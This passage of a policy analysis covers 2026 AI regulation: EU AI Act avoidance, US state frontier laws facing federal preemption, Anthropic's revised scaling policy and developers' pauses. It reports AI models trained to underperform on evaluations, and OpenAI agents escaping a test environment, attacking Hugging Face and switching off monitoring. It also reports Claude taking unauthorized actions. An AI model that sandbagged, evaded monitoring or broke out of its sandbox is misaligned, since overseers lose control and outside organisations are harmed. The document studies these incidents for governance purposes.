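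- **The whole Act.** A company could run its AI outside the EU and have a person there use the output to make decisions about people in Europe. It could then argue that nobody in the EU uses the output of an AI system, only a human decision.
- **Certain duties, through an exemption.** A company could describe commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as "open source" while withholding what others would need to use it.
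- **A stricter category.** A company could sell an educational tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because education falls in the high-risk category.

Much of this concerns companies that build products on top of models. The open-source exemption, for example, doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Frontier developers have more to gain from staying out of the systemic-risk category, which usually means using less than 10^25 operations to train a model.

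A developer could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one (distillation) and sell only the smaller one. This works only if officials don't count the larger model's training towards the smaller model's total. A developer could also spread training over so many devices that the total is hard to measure. Officials can also classify a model by its abilities, so a developer might choose tests on which the model does badly, or train it to do badly. Yew and colleagues cite research in which a model's test performance depended on whether the user entered a password.

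These methods differ greatly in their effect on safety. A distilled model may be less dangerous than the model it was distilled from, but if it is nearly as capable, the public faces much the same risk with fewer required tests. Training a model to underperform on evaluations is worse, because the developer then has a completed evaluation with a false result. Yew and colleagues liken this to the devices Volkswagen installed to cheat emissions tests. Those devices were illegal, so the comparison suggests that deliberate underperformance is a form of evasion and doesn't meet their own definition.

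Only some of these methods depend on uncertainty. The research exemption is tempting because nobody knows exactly where research ends and commercial work begins, so clearer wording would make it harder to abuse. Clearer wording wouldn't stop a developer from training a model just below the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is possible because the number is precise. For problems of classification, Yew and colleagues suggest that independent assessors, rather than the companies themselves, should judge the risk.

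Their list is a set of hypotheses. In mid-2025 they found little documented avoision of the Act, and relied on older cases from other fields. In one, Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to save tax, then removed the rear seats so it would count as a light truck under milder environmental rules. Such cases are evidence that companies exploit categories, but they don't show that AI developers have done so. European courts could also reject some of the methods on the list.

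Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or raise development costs by up to 17 percent. A cost of €400,000 is trivial for a frontier developer. A frontier developer that did try to escape the Act would more plausibly do so to release a model sooner or disclose less about it than to save money.

### Working out what the rules mean

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* takes a more favourable view of legal ambiguity. It argues that legislators can't say in advance what makes an AI system robust enough, because the technology keeps changing, so companies and officials have to work it out on real systems.

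Suppose a company is developing software to screen job applicants. The Act requires the software to be robust. The company can join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops the product under official supervision, and propose a way to test robustness. Officials comment on the test, the company revises it, and the two sides write a joint report on what worked. After many such reports, officials can see which methods recur and write them into standards or propose a change to the law. Standards written too early might specify the wrong test and soon need replacing.

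The evidence for this process is encouraging but limited. In one exercise, more than fifty companies tried out the Act's draft requirements and helped recommend improvements. In a smaller study of the human oversight rules, participants found the vagueness a problem but valued the flexibility that came with it. Companies can evidently help officials interpret a rule, but neither exercise shows that they test their products more carefully while the rule is vague.

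*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* says that the uncertainty it defends should be temporary and does not excuse legislators who leave rules vague on purpose. It also warns that companies with more money and expertise can steer the interpretation of the rules in their own favour. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Both companies know more than most officials about testing frontier models, but they would also benefit from standards that they already meet.

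Small companies have less influence and often less legal advice. Tao and colleagues examined twelve tools that claim to help companies check their compliance with the Act. They tested eight of the tools on six sample cases each, and the resulting reports often used uncertain language and restated duties instead of recommending specific steps. A company that relies on such tools could break a rule while believing it had complied.

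The Signatory Taskforce is probably the closest thing to a sandbox for frontier models. The AI Office chairs this group of companies that have signed the Code, and developers and officials can use it to agree on how to apply the Code. Officials can still ask Meta, which has not signed, for information about its methods, but other developers are less likely to learn from the answers.

The year without enforcement also gave developers time to work with the AI Office. A developer could try a new way of testing without risking a fine for an honest mistake. It could also have done nothing, which is the main weakness of the learning argument. If a developer postpones an outside evaluation until the Commission explains what counts as adequate, the Commission has one fewer example to work from.

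The learning argument applies to uncertainty about what a rule requires, but not about when it will start, because companies learn nothing about robustness by waiting to hear whether a deadline will move. Postponing the high-risk duties could still help if standards bodies use the extra time to finish their work.

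## State frontier AI laws under the threat of federal preemption

The EU's duties for frontier models were fairly certain to stay in force, even where their exact requirements were unclear. American state laws have been less certain to last. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, while the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override such laws. No large developer appears to have openly refused to comply with California's law in its first eleven months. Developers may have expected the law to survive, or it may have required little that they weren't already doing.

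### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Kodama and Chen list the dangers these frameworks must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; AI systems that commit crimes such as murder or extortion on their own; and systems that escape human control.

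Normally every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must let risk staff report dangers anonymously. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

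New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator and renew every two years. The act has no whistleblower protections, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

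Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, starting in 2028. If auditors check a developer against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to pass.

In November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It says the law is deliberately loose because legislators didn't know enough to write good technical rules. They instead let companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which officials could then check and use to write better rules. The guide says California still has to become better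 able to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Developers have therefore had two kinds of doubt about SB 53: what it requires, and whether it will last.

### Attempts to displace the state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump signed an executive order that December. According to Broadband Breakfast, it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order didn't overturn any state law. To do that, the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

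As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down SB 53. The known lawsuits concern other laws. xAI has sued over a separate California law that makes companies reveal their training data. Colorado replaced its AI Act while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, so a company that had put off preparing for the original act saved money.

Federal opposition may have had more effect on state legislators than on existing laws. Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds, and it required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*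 (2026). Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a bipartisan framework. A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of all three state laws. The word "new" might exempt duties that already applied. If so, the bill would threaten Illinois's audits more than California's frameworks.

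The prospects for federal preemption changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and Trahan released her outline for letting stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, and that the new version of the bill would expand incident reporting.

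| Date | Event | Likely effect on the chance that state frontier laws survive |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes the ten-year ban | Rises |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the executive order | Falls |
| July 23, 2026 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act | Falls |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win the House and Senate | Rises |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan proposes to keep stricter state laws | Rises |

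The last column is an inference from the events, since nobody appears to have asked developers what chance they gave the laws. Each fall in that chance also meant developers could expect weaker rules, so the table can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

In early December 2026, all three state laws remained in place and Congress had not passed a preemption statute. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's original act, but no court had tested that theory. A preemption law that removes stricter state rules now looks unlikely before 2029. A strong federal law isn't assured either, because Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 most bills need, and Trump could veto it.

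### What developers published and asked for

OpenAI already had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, when SB 53 took effect. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, OpenAI describes the new document as an explanation of how its practices match regulatory requirements.

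OpenAI's document is weak evidence that the company expected California's law to survive. A company that expected state laws to disappear would have had less reason to write it, but OpenAI may have written it largely for Europe, where enforcement was about to begin. The document uses the same four risk categories as the EU's Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53's list leaves out.

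OpenAI's lobbying is also hard to interpret. In August 2025, its global affairs chief asked California's governor to accept participation in the EU's Code or a federal agreement as compliance with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that a year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, and that it had also backed the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. A company with that plan could support SB 53 while expecting a similar federal law to replace it.

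### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In its system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

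OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that earlier checked companies' Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If the framework required them, releasing the model without them would have violated SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and its internal safety group confirmed this judgment. But OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones.

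Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. SB 53 would have let OpenAI fix the wording with little effort.

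Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to have been no official finding on the allegation by early December 2026, so it remains unproven.

The dispute had little to do with preemption. OpenAI argued that it had complied with SB 53, not that the law might be invalidated. The ambiguous wording at issue was OpenAI's own, and a court that gave developers the benefit of the doubt about their own ambiguous promises would encourage them to write more such promises. The case could also discourage caution. OpenAI rated the model "High" without firm evidence, and that rating exposed it to the accusation. A developer that wanted to avoid legal trouble might wait for proof before using the higher rating.

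The Midas Project made a similar complaint in September about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, major models that OpenAI released after adopting the Frontier Governance Framework in May. It said OpenAI had not published the risk levels it promised in that framework for each of the four categories. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. A missing level in a system card doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one. However, the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the missing level for that category is the hardest for OpenAI to explain.

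### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Kwon and Casper explain that employees may work with versions that do not refuse any requests, and may let a model read the company's code or start training runs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

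Both laws do require a developer's framework to address internal use, and both require the developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess a model in January and retrain it every day in February without reporting anything, as long as it considered each change minor. By March the model might be much more capable. The next quarterly summary would give officials the developer's conclusions without the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to check them.

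In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Three of the four types of incident that Kodama and Chen list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls. The OpenAI models got around a control when they broke out of the test environment, but lawyers could argue about whether they did it by deception.

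OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Developers evidently report some incidents without a clear legal duty to do so, but outsiders can't tell how many they leave out. California says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of its agents (AI systems that act on their own) more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full set of incidents from investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Nobody appears to have published how many reports developers have sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

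OpenAI's request that August would partly close the gap. It wanted SB 53 to require that models be monitored for serious incidents during training and testing, and it defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition. OpenAI reported in October that some agents had been able to switch off its own monitoring. That would seem to fall outside the definition, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls.

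OpenAI said its own precautions had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI has already paid for these safeguards, so it would gain from a rule that made its rivals pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a legal requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might still be needed.

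California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on general legal doctrines rather than SB 53. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with penalties of up to $1 million under SB 53. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

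The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left laws of general application in place, so even a developer sure that Congress would preempt SB 53 had a legal reason to secure its tests.

### Familiar duties or lasting laws

Whether the threat of preemption changes a developer's behaviour depends on how much the state law requires beyond what the developer already does. Suppose a duty would add $100,000 to a developer's costs, and ignoring it would certainly bring a $1 million fine if the law survived. The developer would comply as long as it put the law's chance of survival above 10 percent. If the duty added $800,000 instead, the threshold would be 80 percent. If the developer's estimate then fell from 90 to 60 percent, it would stop complying with the costlier duty but would still comply with the cheaper one.

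Most of SB 53's duties probably resemble the first. CSIS found that the stricter state proposals failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. Developers would have published frameworks under such a law even if they thought it might well be preempted.

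xAI's conduct at the end of 2025 also suggests that the burden of a duty mattered more than its prospects. On December 29 it sued to block the training-data law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Two days later it issued its framework under SB 53. Both laws came from California, took effect in January and faced the same executive order. xAI fought the one that threatened its secrets and complied with the one that let it write its own rules. This is only one company, though, and its lawyers may simply have thought the training-data law easier to defeat.

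There is less evidence that developers complied because they expected the laws to survive. The 99 to 1 vote gave them reason to expect this, and OpenAI supported stricter laws in New York and Illinois. But there is no direct evidence of what any developer believed, and OpenAI's support is equally consistent with its plan for a national standard. Existing practice better explains why developers complied with the requirement to publish frameworks. It doesn't explain compliance with duties that were new to them, such as the quarterly summaries, and outsiders can't see how carefully companies carry those out.

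### A comparison that could separate the two explanations

Illinois's audits offer a better test because they are expensive for some developers and familiar to others. A researcher could record each month how far every developer had got with its preparations, such as hiring an auditor and giving it access to models, and estimate

preparation = developer effect + month effect + β × (added cost × chance of survival) + error

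where the added cost is what the audits require beyond the developer's existing outside evaluations. If developers prepare only because the duty is familiar, β should be close to zero. If they respond to the law's prospects, β should be positive, because the developers with the most new work would slow down when preemption looked likely and speed up when it didn't.

Suppose one developer already uses outside evaluators and another doesn't. Between October 2026 and March 2027, the first goes from eight completed steps to nine, and the second from two to six. The second gains three more steps than the first, as one would expect if the November election reassured it. Coal-plant owners in Florida and Texas likewise caught up on scrubbers after a court kept them under the pollution rule.

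The approach of 2028 would also make the second developer hurry, whatever happened in Congress. The researcher should therefore check whether that developer had slowed down after the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, because an approaching deadline can't explain a slowdown. California's lawsuit is another complication, because it came three days before Trahan's outline and gave every developer a reason to take more care. To allow for that, the researcher could also follow the same companies' preparations for the EU's rules. The lawsuit might speed up preparations for both state and EU rules, but Congress can't displace European law.

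There are few developers, and they don't publish most of this information, but researchers could run a smaller test with public documents. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does. Researchers could compare successive versions of developers' frameworks, as Zhu did, to see whether developers added the detail before the November election or only after it.

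## Pause commitments dropped and pauses taken in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing and releasing models if its safeguards fell short, blaming its rivals and the poor prospects for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some training and held back several models later that year. The pauses came after AI agents had acted outside their developers' control. Congress passed no frontier AI law in that time, so unsettled federal rules can't by themselves explain why Anthropic dropped its promise and both companies later paused work.

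### Anthropic's promise before and after

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the industry's first safety framework, originally said that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, compares it with the earlier versions.

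| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall short | Anthropic would pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Promised, with a right to do less if rivals did less | Promised only if rivals adopt them too or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
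| Models that can automate AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No commitment to write one |
| Public reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's old promise had exceptions that made it weaker than it sounded. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version also let Anthropic loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic didn't correct them.

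Both the old and the new policy let Anthropic respond to its rivals, but under the new one, uncertainty about what they are doing leads to less precaution. The old policy kept strong safeguards in place until Anthropic had grounds to lower them, while the new one keeps weaker safeguards in place until Anthropic has grounds to raise them.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters and security controls against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. But it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason. Zhu had found similar gaps in companies' accounts of their revisions.

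### Uncertainty or confidence that no law was coming

Anthropic argued mainly that risk depends on every frontier developer. It said that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness and the limits of current testing methods. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

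Suppose that a pause would be worth 4 to Anthropic in lower risk and a better reputation. It would cost 10 if rivals carried on and nothing if a law made them stop too. If *q* is the chance of such a law, the pause is worthwhile when

4 > 10(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above 60 percent. A fall in *q* from 70 to 50 percent would be enough to end the promise, and it would also increase uncertainty. A further fall to 10 percent would make the promise even less attractive, although uncertainty would shrink.

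Karnofsky's remark suggests that Anthropic thought *q* was low. By Anthropic's own account, then, growing confidence that no adequate law was coming mattered more than uncertainty. Uncertainty may still have shaped the replacement, which left Anthropic room to do more if its rivals did. That flexibility is most useful to a company that doesn't know how its rivals will behave.

Anthropic may also have been responding to California's SB 53, which lets the state hold a developer to its published framework. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise less than eight weeks later. However, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had recently published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. If California can enforce only that document, the promise in the RSP created little legal risk. Nobody appears to have produced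 evidence that SB 53 prompted the change.

### Whether an honest policy is better than a strict one

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing such a model would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A real pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have cost Anthropic money. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger too high and then defends the release would probably cause much less alarm.

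They also fear that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact. An independent reviewer checks a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the redactions significant.

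The case for the change is that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept the promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause and argued that its model added little to the existing danger. Using the clause would have given it a reason to understate the risk. The old thresholds already gave it a similar incentive, because declaring that a model had reached one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. OpenAI had faced a similar problem over its "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

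Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be open about such limits than to make promises a company won't keep. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic's promise was already empty, but less so if the promise would have made the company hesitate even once, which nobody outside it can know. They also point out that, if competition is the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

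### What the companies paused

Most of the pauses followed the escapes from tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer. Google has reported similar cases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

| 2026 | Company | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training | Two weeks |
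| Summer | Anthropic | Suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed the start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one | Until they meet its standards |

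Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed systems in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had previously argued that advancing capabilities were no immediate reason to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards.

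Suspending a cybersecurity test is a precaution against accidents during the test, but it also means the developer learns less about what its model can do. If Anthropic released a model before resuming the tests, the pause could have made that release riskier.

### Six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the training delay in an essay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main passage. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) and better security. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that Anthropic would extend it if progress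 by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic had not stopped a training run, although several headlines described a halt or a delayed release. Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already switched, and more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to its share prospectus, cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 100 are therefore about 2 percent of the company, but a larger share of the teams that build its models. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

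Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is modest compared with the speed of progress. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

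Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

Some safety researchers wanted much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

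### Checking a delay from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, so outsiders can't easily confirm that training would otherwise have started then. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and was now refining them, as it would have done anyway.

The prospectus gives some reason to believe the company. On October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, mainly to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the delay, accepts that it probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was almost certainly the one Amodei announced five weeks later as a safety measure.

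METR could offer a better check, because Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If evaluators could see the original schedule and publish their findings, others wouldn't have to rely on Anthropic's word. Evaluators could also check another new measure, a trial rule that keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. The rule exempts safety work, and for now Anthropic alone decides which work qualifies.

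### Whether expected regulation played a part

Under federal policy in 2026, developers had little to fear from releasing a model early. The White House cancelled an executive order on AI in May and issued one in June that relied on voluntary testing. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is also voluntary.

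The accord came after the August pauses, and Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators earlier in September. The companies may have known what the White House was planning, but a voluntary accord would have given them only a weak reason to stop training.

Anthropic's November delay also could not have been a reaction to Democrats winning Congress on November 3 or to California suing OpenAI later that month, because the company had disclosed it by October 26. The company could have anticipated either event, however, and the events may have influenced when it announced the delay. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also proposed a federal law, five weeks before a new Congress was due to meet.

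Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Avoiding an accident could therefore help it avoid stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also described fast-changing AI laws as a source of uncertainty about developing and selling its products. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list ran to more than 90 pages. In the same document, it attributed the training delay to the risk of theft.

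The accidents are a better explanation, at least for the summer pauses. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if that attack had happened to it. His later statement that no incident caused the November delay doesn't contradict this, because a company can raise its standards after a rival's accident without having had another of its own.

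Staff at frontier developers also applied pressure by signing an open letter about the pace of AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result. By November, Anthropic faced protests outside its headquarters and a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that it was not a safe AI lab.

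Competition seems to have restrained Anthropic less than the company had predicted in February. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), yet Anthropic went ahead with its delay. However, Anthropic kept selling models and had released new ones on November 9, and OpenAI's pauses had made slowing down less of a competitive disadvantage.

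Existing law may have prevented a larger pause. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was probably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Two developers might each be willing to pause if the other did, but if their lawyers can't tell whether such an agreement is legal, both may keep going. Clear permission from the government could then lead developers to take more precautions, even if the government didn't require them.

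### The charge of self-interest

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. He thinks regulators should be able to block training or release when safeguards haven't kept up with a model's abilities.

Critics say such rules would protect the companies asking for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that rules made for companies with large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing of Anthropic's June call for an industry-wide slowdown, which came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at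 a valuation near $1 trillion.

The charge is most plausible for costs that don't grow with a company's size. Suppose testing and embedded evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September, so it would pay roughly 0.14 percent of that. A challenger with revenue of $500 million would pay 10 percent. An exemption for smaller developers would reduce the problem, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model.

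The effect of the waiting period depends on how Congress defines it. If it covered only models that advance the industry's frontier, a company behind the frontier could skip it and catch up. If it covered every company's own best model, all of them would wait, and the leader could more easily stay ahead. Either version would restrict Anthropic. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it.

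In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the same charge against one of Amodei's earlier essays, judging him sincere. Sincerity is hard to establish, because a company could ask for a law that binds everyone either because it believed the danger was real or because it wanted to burden its rivals. Sincerity also wouldn't settle whether the rules are good.

In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei opposes broad federal preemption of state laws and says states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also writes that a company that complies with an AI law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company concerned only with its own position would probably want federal law to replace stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Both of Amodei's positions would disadvantage Anthropic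 if Congress adopted them, although the company could still drop either one once negotiations over a bill began.

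## US export restrictions and the models withheld from British testers

Anthropic and OpenAI paused voluntarily in 2026, but they may have had less say over who tested their models. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. There is good evidence for the request, but it is less clear that either the request or uncertainty about American rules explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

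### Access by agreement

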